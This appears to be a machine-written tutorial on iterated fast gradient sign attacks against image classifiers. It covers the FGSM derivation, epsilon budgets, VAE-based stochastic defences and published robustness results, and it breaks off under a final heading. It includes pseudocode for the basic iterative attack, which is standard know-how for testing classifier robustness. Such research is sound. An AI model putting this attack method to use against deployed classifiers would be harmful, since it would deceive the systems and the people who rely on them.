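# Iterated fast gradient sign attacks on image classifiers: the method, its epsilon budget, and the effect of stochastic models

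## Image classifiers, input gradients and variational autoencoders

The iterated fast gradient sign method alters an image in many small steps so that an image classifier mislabels it, while keeping every pixel close to its original value. Researchers use it mainly to test how well classifiers resist deliberate manipulation. The method relies on a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how changing each pixel affects the classifier's error. Most classifiers yield the same gradient each time for the same image, but a model that draws random numbers while it classifies yields a different one on every run, which makes the attack harder to carry out and its results harder to interpret. Many such models contain a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses an image into a short random code and rebuilds the image from that code.

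### Images, classifiers and the loss

A program represents an image as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A grey-scale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder* (Luo and Pfister, 2018) also uses pictures from the much larger ImageNet collection at 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers per picture. "Pixel value" usually means one of these numbers, even in colour images, where each pixel has three.

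Some authors store pixel values as integers from 0 to 255, while others divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. One unit on the integer scale is about 0.004 on the other, so readers need to know which scale is used to interpret the size of an attack.

A classifier is a function that takes the vector x and returns one probability for each class. A neural network first computes a score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine the scores for each image.

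The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the true label y. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write for a single image as

loss(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. A high loss and a wrong label usually go together, though they are different things: in a ten-class problem the true class can win with a probability of 0.3 if the other nine share the rest thinly. Attackers push the loss up because it changes smoothly with the pixels, whereas the label jumps.

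### Two gradients of one loss

Training and attack differentiate the same loss with respect to different quantities. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. The training program computes how the loss, summed over a batch of labelled images, would change with each weight, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a trained classifier.

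An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would change with each pixel. The result is the input gradient, which shows the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. For example, if a three-pixel image has an input gradient of (2.0, −0.5, 0.1), brightening the first pixel or darkening the second raises the loss, while changing the third has little effect. Increasing the first pixel by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss. This estimate is accurate only near the current image, because the gradient changes as the pixels change.

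Backpropagation computes the input gradient as well as the weight gradient used in training. It starts at the loss and applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. One backward pass is enough whether the image has 784 numbers or 268,203. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) relied on this efficiency in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* when they proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack from which the iterated attack was developed.

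### The discovery of 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that have been slightly and deliberately changed so that a network misclassifies them. Researchers had already studied deliberate evasion of learned systems; Kurakin and colleagues cite work by Dalvi and colleagues from 2004. But it was surprising that such small changes could defeat networks that were then setting records in image recognition. Most people in the field had assumed that a network that labels a picture correctly will also correctly label very similar pictures.

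Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce it, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because finding an exact solution is intractable for a deep network, they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for a weighting at which the label flipped. They applied this method to various photographs that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, had classified correctly. The network labelled the altered copies "ostrich", though they looked like the originals to a human viewer.

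On MNIST, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits barely readable but still left accuracy at 51%. The small size of the adversarial changes matters more than the 0% itself, which the search was designed to produce. Damage depends far more on the direction of a change than on its size, and random noise almost never points in a harmful direction.

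The altered images also fooled networks other than the one Szegedy and colleagues had used to make them, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The 2013 search needed the network's loss and its gradient, so it required access to the model's internals. Kurakin and colleagues also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the architecture and parameter values, which is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot see the weights and may have to craft images on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target.

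Papers differ on what a white-box attacker knows. In the strict sense, the attacker knows the architecture and weights of every component, including any defences. If the model samples at random, the only thing hidden from this attacker is the random numbers the model will draw at test time. Luo and Pfister call their attacks white-box, although their attacker knows only the classifier and is unaware of the defence in front of it. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) let the attacker differentiate through the classifier but not know that a detector is screening the inputs. Withstanding these weaker attackers is a much easier test for a defence than withstanding a strict white-box attacker.

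Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) count a targeted attack, such as the one that produced the ostriches, as successful when the wrong class chosen by the attacker has a higher probability than all others, and an untargeted attack as successful when any wrong class has a higher probability than the right one. Untargeted attacks therefore succeed more easily, but the resulting error is sometimes trivial. Kurakin and colleagues point out that on ImageNet it can amount to confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

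### Measuring the change, and measuring the damage

Whether a change to an image counts as "small" depends on how its size is measured, and two measures are common. If δᵢ is the change to pixel i, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all δᵢ², which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm, also called the max norm, is the largest |δᵢ|.

Take a three-pixel image with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and two altered copies:

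| Altered image | Change | l-infinity norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.53, 0.17, 0.83) | (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) | 0.03 | 0.052 |
| (0.55, 0.20, 0.80) | (0.05, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The copy with three modest changes is closer to the original under the l-infinity norm, although the l2 distance is slightly smaller for the copy with one larger change. The two norms differ more as more pixels change. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the l-infinity norm of the change is 0.031 and the l2 norm is about 1.74. A limit on the l-infinity norm therefore lets an attacker change every pixel, as long as no single value changes much. The iterated fast gradient sign method works under such a limit, called the epsilon budget.

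Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Kurakin and colleagues measured it without using the term. For each attack method and each value of epsilon, they altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and recorded the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on both the altered images and the originals.

They also warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. If an attack fails on an image, a better attack with the same budget may still succeed. A robust accuracy of 60% therefore means that the classifier gets at most 60% right against the best possible attack, and perhaps far less. Studies also calculate accuracy over different sets of images. For a two-class test on airplanes and frogs, Li and colleagues attacked only the 1,577 images that all their models had already labelled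 correctly, so every model started from 100%.

### The variational autoencoder

In an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder network compresses the image into a short vector, the latent code, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) adds a random draw between the two networks.

1. The encoder reads the image x and outputs two vectors, a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), with one entry of each for every coordinate of the code.
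2. A random number generator supplies a vector ξ of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. The latent code is z = μ(x) + σ(x) × ξ, multiplied coordinate by coordinate.
4. The decoder turns z into an image, the reconstruction.

Suppose the code has two coordinates and the encoder outputs μ = (1.0, −0.5) and σ = (0.2, 0.1). A draw of ξ = (0.5, −1.0) gives the code (1.1, −0.6). A second pass over the same image might draw ξ = (−1.0, 0.3) and give the code (0.8, −0.47). The decoder then returns a slightly different picture.

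Training maximises an objective with two terms:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over random codes. In a common version of the model, it equals minus half the squared pixel error, plus a constant, so it is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. In the other term, q(z | x) is the normal distribution given by the encoder, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed standard normal distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q is from p. Each coordinate of the code contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 and grows as μ and σ move away from those values. The first coordinate in the example above, with μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.2, contributes 1.63.

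The reconstruction term favours a spread near zero, since noise in the code blurs the result. The divergence term penalises a tiny spread, because −log σ² grows without limit as σ shrinks. A trained VAE balances the two and keeps some noise. Designers can shift this balance by putting a weight, usually written β, on the divergence term, so they partly control how much noise an attacker later faces. Luo and Pfister lowered β to get sharper reconstructions with less randomness.

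Kingma and Welling wrote the code as μ + σ × ξ so that backpropagation could pass through μ and σ into the encoder. This works because all the randomness is in ξ, which does not depend on the weights. Backpropagation can continue through the encoder to the pixels, so a random draw does not by itself prevent a gradient attack.

VAEs also have adversarial examples, in which a small change to the input makes the decoder reconstruct a different image. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attacked several VAEs this way and, because the models are stochastic, averaged 128 attempts for each measurement. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, summarise the earlier experiments as finding VAEs harder to attack than comparable deterministic models, but still vulnerable.

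### Three ways into classification

A VAE outputs images, so it needs some addition before it can help to assign labels. Researchers have tried three arrangements.

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, kept the variational autoencoder's random encoder and replaced its image decoder with a network that predicts the label from the sampled code z. Their training loss is cross-entropy plus β times the divergence term. For MNIST they used a code of 256 coordinates, followed by a single softmax layer. At test time the model can classify a single sampled code or average the probabilities from several. Alemi and colleagues tried both, averaging over 12 codes. An altered image may fool such a stochastic classifier on one draw and fail on the next, so its robust accuracy can be interpreted only if the number of codes per prediction is also given.

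Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they compute label probabilities directly from the image. Li and colleagues instead built a "deep Bayes" classifier from VAE-style models of how images and labels occur together. For each candidate label, the classifier draws ten latent codes that suit the image under that label and uses them to estimate the joint probability of the image and label. A softmax over the logarithms of these estimates gives the label probabilities. An image unlike anything in the training data should have a low joint probability with every label, and the detectors Li and colleagues built rely on this property.

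A VAE can be used as a purifier in front of an ordinary classifier. The VAE reconstructs the image, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes, and the classifier sees only the reconstruction. Luo and Pfister trained their VAE on unaltered images and left the classifier unchanged. Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, objected that a model trained to copy its input may also copy the adversarial changes. They trained theirs on pairs, with an attacked image as the input and the clean original as the desired output, and made 12 attacked versions of every training image. The classifier behind a purifier can be entirely deterministic, in which case all the randomness comes from sampling the VAE's latent code.

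## From one signed step to many, 2014–2016

In 2013, attackers had to run a general-purpose optimiser on every image. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that search with FGSM, a formula that needs only one gradient. They derived it by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels, which makes the most damaging change within a given budget easy to calculate. The iterated attack of 2016 applies the same formula in small steps, so it relies on the linear approximation only over short distances.

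### Deriving the single step

Let g be the input gradient of the loss at the image x, and let δ be the attacker's change, with one entry per pixel value. Near x, the loss is close to its tangent:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ over all pixels. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible, with no entry of δ larger than ε in size. Since the limit applies to each entry separately, the attacker can choose every δᵢ on its own. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is −ε. In both cases the pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the sum. The best change is therefore

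δ = ε × sign(g),

where the sign function turns each entry of g into +1, −1 or 0. The predicted rise in the loss is

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The quantity ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, is the l1 norm of the gradient.

For the three-pixel input gradient used earlier, (2.0, −0.5, 0.1), and a budget of 0.01, FGSM changes the pixels by 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, and the tangent predicts a gain of 0.026 in the loss. The third pixel has a twentieth of the first pixel's influence but moves just as far, because an l-infinity budget limits each pixel separately. Under an l2 budget, the attacker would instead move each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so most of the change would go to the first pixel.

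The derivation also explains why random noise does so little harm. If the attacker picked the signs by tossing coins, the gain would average zero, and its typical size would be ε times the l2 norm of g. When the entries of g are similar in magnitude, the signed step's gain is about √n times that typical size. This factor is 28 for an MNIST digit, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 518 for a colour photograph at 299 × 299 pixels.

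The formula is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model that computes one weighted sum of the pixels. The loss always rises as the weighted sum moves towards the wrong class, so no other change within the budget can raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after one signed step with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

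### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the derivation to argue that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected instead that deep networks are extremely nonlinear. They had compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to each of them.

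If a unit computes the weighted sum w·x, adding ε × sign(w) to its input x raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs. For fixed ε and m, this increase is proportional to n. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum rises by about 0.25 for an image of 784 numbers and by about 84 for one of 268,203. Many changes, each too small to notice, add up to a large change in the output. Deep networks contain many nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. For example, the common rectified linear unit returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

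If this account is right, an attack designed for linear models should also damage deep networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one signed step made a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deeper model in which each unit returns the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is a quarter of the range from black to white, a large change that people can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are effectively either ink or no ink, so people can still recognise the digits.

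Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε along the signed direction for one digit. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial images lay only in tiny scattered pockets. They then gave the images that had fooled the maxout network to two simpler models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function network. The latter is far from linear and is confident only near stored templates. When maxout and softmax both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when maxout and the radial basis function network both erred. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks trained on the same data come to resemble the same linear classifier, which would explain why an image made to fool one network often fools others.

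The high error rates under FGSM show that a linear approximation of the loss is useful for finding a harmful direction, but they don't establish that linearity causes the harm. A signed step succeeds whenever it produces a misclassified image, no matter how much the loss curves along the way.

### Evidence against a purely linear account

The first detailed criticism concerned the role of dimension. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out that the weighted sum w·x also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes. The ratio of the attacker's contribution to the original sum then stays constant, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

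To test whether images with more pixels are more fragile, Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on 3s and 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed a change with an l2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so having more than fifty times as many pixels did not make the images more fragile.

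They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 × 100 pixels with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images per class gives the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. An attacker must turn the whole right half grey to push an image to the class boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. Although artificial, the problem contradicts the 2014 paper's claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not its weaker claim that a linear model can have them.

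Tanay and Griffin proposed a geometric cause instead. Natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and training fixes the class boundary only where it crosses that sheet. Elsewhere the boundary can tilt until it lies almost flat against the sheet. Every image then has a misclassified neighbour a short distance off the sheet, even though the classifier makes few errors on it.

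The linear account also assumes that the gradient at the original image still holds at the altered one. A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) wrote an algorithm that finds every region along a straight line between two images, and applied it to lines from test images to their FGSM copies. The lines crossed many regions, whereas each would have stayed in one if the linear account held exactly. In one comparison, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

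Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, because the number of regions would matter little if the gradient were nearly the same in all of them. The average error was above 250%. They found that in networks trained to resist attacks, the same change in the input crossed up to five times fewer regions. Their more robust networks were therefore more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

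*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives evidence on the other side. It measured the target class's logit along a straight line from an original image to an adversarial one. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation between position and logit exceeded 0.9. The two results are compatible, because one logit can rise almost steadily along one line while the full gradient, which has hundreds or thousands of entries, changes a great deal in other directions. The adversarial images also differed, since Carlini and Wagner used an optimiser that finds much closer ones than FGSM does. Once an attacker has found a good direction, the logit may well rise almost linearly along it, but the gradient at the starting image need not reveal that direction.

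Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of the problem to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of the class had roughly 20. They argue that because the set fills so much of the space, almost any image lies close to it.

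The linear view nevertheless remains in use. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of images altered so that networks cannot learn from them, measures how linear a network is by how much its accuracy drops under FGSM. Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that robust networks have fewer linear regions casts doubt on this measure, because a large drop may instead reflect a fragile network.

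Salvatore and colleagues object that the linear theory does not easily explain why many steps work better than one. Extra steps can help only because the gradient changes along the way. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so each step would repeat the signs of the previous one and the iterated attack would end at the same point as FGSM.

### The iterated attack

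In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues introduced what they named the basic iterative method, also known as iterated FGSM. It divides the movement into short signed steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. In pseudocode, for pixel values from 0 to 255:

```
given: image X, true label y, budget epsilon, step size alpha, count N

A = X
repeat N times:
    g = gradient of loss(A, y) with respect to A
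    A = A + alpha * sign(g)
    A = min(X + epsilon, max(X - epsilon, A))   (clip to the budget)
    A = min(255, max(0, A))                     (clip to legal pixel values)
return A
```

The clip to the budget limits each pixel's distance from its value in the original image X, not from the result of the previous step, so no pixel ends more than ε from its starting value, however many steps the attack takes. The clip to legal values keeps the result a valid image. With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 250 can fall to 234 but can rise only to 255. Kurakin and colleagues wrote both clips as one formula. The order of the clips makes no difference, because the original value always lies inside both ranges.

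The attack starts at the original image. Starting from a random point inside the budget became standard only from 2017.

Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1, so each step moved a pixel by one unit on the 0–255 scale. For the number of steps they took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. A pixel whose gradient never changes sign reaches the edge of the budget after ε steps, and the few remaining steps allow for some reversals. Kurakin and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic that lets the attack reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. Each step needs its own backward pass, so at ε = 16 the iterated attack requires twenty times as many gradients as FGSM.

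They also defined a targeted variant, the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacker runs the network on the original image, notes the class with the lowest probability, and keeps that class as the target throughout. The update then subtracts the signed gradient in place of adding it:

A = A − α × sign(gradient of loss(A, least likely class)).

This lowers the loss for the target class and so raises its probability. Both clipping steps stay the same. On ImageNet the least likely class is usually unrelated to the true one, so a successful attack makes the network classify, for example, a dog as an aeroplane.

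### Two pixels worked by hand

A small example shows how one step can fail where several succeed. Let u and v be the changes to two pixels, let the budget be 8, and let the loss be

L(u, v) = u + v(3 − u).

The original image is the point (0, 0), where L = 0. The gradient is (1 − v, 3 − u), which equals (1, 3) at the start. Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full budget, to (8, 8). The linear approximation at the start gives a gain of 8 × (1 + 3) = 32, but the actual loss at (8, 8) is 8 + 8 × (3 − 8) = −32, so the attack has lowered the classifier's loss.

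The iterated attack with a step size of 2 begins in the same direction and then turns:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Position after the step | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 4) | 12 |
| 3 | (−3, 3) | (−2, 6) | 28 |
| 4 | (−5, 5) | (−4, 8) | 52 |
| 5 | (−7, 7) | (−6, 8), clipped from (−6, 10) | 66 |
| 6 | (−7, 9) | (−8, 8), clipped from (−8, 10) | 80 |

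Once v exceeds 1, raising u lowers the loss, so the gradient at (2, 2) makes the attack start lowering the first pixel. Clipping first takes effect at step five, when the second pixel has used up its budget and only the first can still move. The attack ends at (−8, 8) with L = 80, the maximum in the box. With one pixel held fixed, L is linear in the other, so the maximum must lie at a corner, and the other three corners give −32, 48 and −96.

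A better choice of ε would not have made the single step succeed. FGSM can reach only points where u and v are equal, and the loss at those points is 4u − u². This loss peaks at 4 when u = 2 and falls below its starting value once u passes 4. Once the step goes past u = 2, a larger budget therefore makes the one-step attack weaker.

The example also shows the limits of iteration. Under Kurakin and colleagues' settings, an attack with ε = 8 would take ten steps of size 1 and stop at (−7, 8) with L = 73, one step short of the corner. An attack that began at (4, 0) would climb to a different corner, (8, −8), where L is only 48, and stay there because every step away from it within the box lowers the loss. Random starting points, which later attacks use, reduce this risk.

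Fixed-length steps cause another problem when the highest loss lies inside the budget rather than at its edge. Suppose the loss for one pixel is −(u − 1)² and the step size is 2. Starting at u = 0, the attack jumps back and forth between 0 and 2 and never reaches the peak at 1. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, illustrate such an oscillation in two dimensions and trace it to the sign function, which discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

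The angle θ between the gradient and the signed step satisfies

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n × ‖g‖₂),

where ‖g‖₂ is the l2 norm. For the gradient (0.5, 0.1) the signed step points along (1, 1), and the angle is 33.7 degrees. Cheng and colleagues replaced the signed step with a rescaled copy of the gradient and clipped the result to the same budget. They report success rates up to 27.5% higher for untargeted black-box attacks. Their argument does not make the 2014 derivation wrong. A signed step gains the most when no pixel may move by more than α in that step. The attacker has to respect only the overall budget, however, and an intermediate step may move some pixels further than α if the final image stays within ε.

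### One step and many steps on real networks

Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3 on 50,000 ImageNet images, with budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. One signed step cut top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, by about half even at the smallest budgets. Increasing the budget up to ε = 32 had little further effect. Accuracy then fell slowly towards zero at ε = 128, by which point the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than the single step for budgets below 48, and it left the images recognisable.

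In a companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) gave exact figures for an Inception v3 network they had trained. The network's top-1 accuracy on unaltered images was about 78%.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
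| Iterative least-likely-class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

FGSM left accuracy at roughly 31% to 37% for budgets from 2 to 32. The basic iterative method reduced top-1 accuracy hardly more than the one-step attacks did, but it reduced top-5 accuracy much more. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct when the true class is among the five most probable. At ε = 16, it was 28.8% under the basic iterative method and 57.2% after one step towards the least likely class. Iteration pushed the true class far down the ranking, while a single step often left it in second or third place.

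With the same budget, step size and number of steps, the least-likely-class method reduced accuracy to 0.7%, compared with 25.9% for the basic iterative method. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the budget for nearly all of the images that the classifier still labelled correctly under the basic method, so the 25.9% figure would greatly overstate its robustness.

Carlini and Wagner compared one-step and iterated versions of the targeted attack. For both, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class and counted a failure only if no ε worked. With randomly chosen target classes, the one-step attack succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, while the iterated attack succeeded on 100%, 100% and 99%. On ImageNet, the successful iterated attacks had an average l-infinity change of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with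 0.064 for the few successful one-step attacks.

The gap on ImageNet arises because a one-step attacker who varies ε searches along a single line from the original image, and with 1,000 classes that line seldom passes through the region of one chosen class. An iterated attacker can turn towards that region. When the attacker accepted any wrong class, both methods succeeded on every ImageNet image, with the same average change of 0.004. Carlini and Wagner note that Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change.

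The difference between one step and many matters most when a network has been trained to resist one-step attacks. Adversarial training continually generates new adversarial examples against the network's current weights and mixes them into the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM this way on MNIST and reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues did the same for ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with one-step adversarial images and chose a random ε for each adversarial image, because networks trained at one fixed ε were robust only at that value.

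The trained network looked highly resistant to one-step attacks, with a top-1 accuracy of 73.9% at ε = 16, against 29.5% for the ordinary network. This benefit disappeared under iterated attacks. At the same ε, the trained network's accuracy was 23.2% under the basic iterative method, slightly below the ordinary network's 25.9%, and 1.5% under the least-likely-class method. Testing with single steps alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

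Tests with FGSM can also mislead because of an effect that Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. Networks trained on FGSM images sometimes classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. The attacker computes the gradient from the true label, and a single signed step leaves such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with an iterated attack, presumably because its output is more varied and harder to predict. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples, but this did not make their networks more robust, and they suspected that they needed much larger ones.

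### Attacks on paper

The iterated attack has a weakness that appears only once its images are printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed original and altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and cropped the photographs automatically using codes printed in the corners. They then classified the cropped photographs with Inception v3. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera.

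To measure what the camera undid, they defined a destruction rate. It covers the images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share of these that the network labelled correctly again once they had been printed and photographed. For each attack and budget they chose 102 images at random, the "average case". The top-1 destruction rates were:

| ε (0–255 scale) | One step | Basic iterative | Least-likely-class |
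|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

At ε = 16, photographing the images undid an eighth of the one-step attacks and nearly three quarters of the least-likely-class attacks. Only about 50 of the 102 images counted toward the one-step rate at that budget, so the percentages are uncertain by several points. The differences between the methods are much larger than that, and the methods rank in the same order at every budget.

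Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks, making the one-step method the strongest and the least-likely-class method the weakest. At ε = 16, the network correctly classified 36.3% of the one-step images before printing and 36.4% in the photographs. Its accuracy rose from 28.4% to 49.0% on the basic iterative images and from 1.0% to 60.0% on the least-likely-class images.

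Iterated perturbations are fragile partly because they are small. A single step moves almost every pixel by the full budget. During an iterated attack, the gradient at some pixels changes sign, so later steps undo earlier ones and these pixels can end well inside the budget. In the worked example, the first pixel was back at its original value halfway through. Printing and photographing add errors to every pixel, and the same error obscures a small change more than a large one.

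The other feature is that the changes depend on one another. A one-step attack relies on the slope at the original image, where each pixel adds to the loss independently. If the camera halves every change, about half of the predicted gain remains. An iterated attack also exploits the curvature of the loss, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on how much the others have changed. In the two-pixel example, 64 of the 80 units of loss at (−8, 8) come from the product of u and v. Halving both changes gives (−4, 4), where the loss is 24, less than a third of the original.

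A further test by Kurakin and colleagues supports this explanation. They picked 102 images that the classifier labelled correctly before alteration and wrongly after it, both times with a confidence of at least 0.8. Selecting images this way lowered the destruction rate for the one-step attack at ε = 16 from 12.5% to 5.1%, but raised it from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. Kurakin and colleagues inferred that iterated attacks often reach high confidence through precise combinations of pixel values, which the camera then disturbs.

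They also applied simple digital distortions to 1,000 images at ε = 16 to find out which parts of the process undid the attacks. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. These changes shift or stretch all pixel values together and leave the differences between neighbouring pixels largely intact. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression alter that fine pattern, and they undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterated attacks. No distortion undid all of the attacks.

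In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial images made in many steps on one network fooled other networks somewhat less often than images made in one step. They therefore recommended single-step attacks for the black-box setting.

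## The epsilon budget: what it limits and how it is chosen

The accuracy figures in the previous section all depend on the budget ε. A network that resists most attacks at 2/255 may resist almost none at 16/255, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated budget.

### A box around the image

The images an attacker may use form a box centred on the original, in which each pixel value x can range from x − ε to x + ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its box is a cube in 3,072 dimensions. The limit applies to each value separately. An attacker can change all 3,072 by ε at once, which moves the image to a corner of the box, but leaving 3,071 of them unchanged does not allow a larger change to the last one. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows a faint pattern over the whole picture but does not allow a single pixel to change from black to white.

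Pixel values cannot go past black or white, so the box is narrower wherever the original is close to either. At 8/255, a value stored in 8 bits can take up to 17 levels, from eight below the original to eight above. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values and therefore up to 17^3072 permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Attackers cannot check them all, so they search the box with gradients.

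### Where the usual values came from

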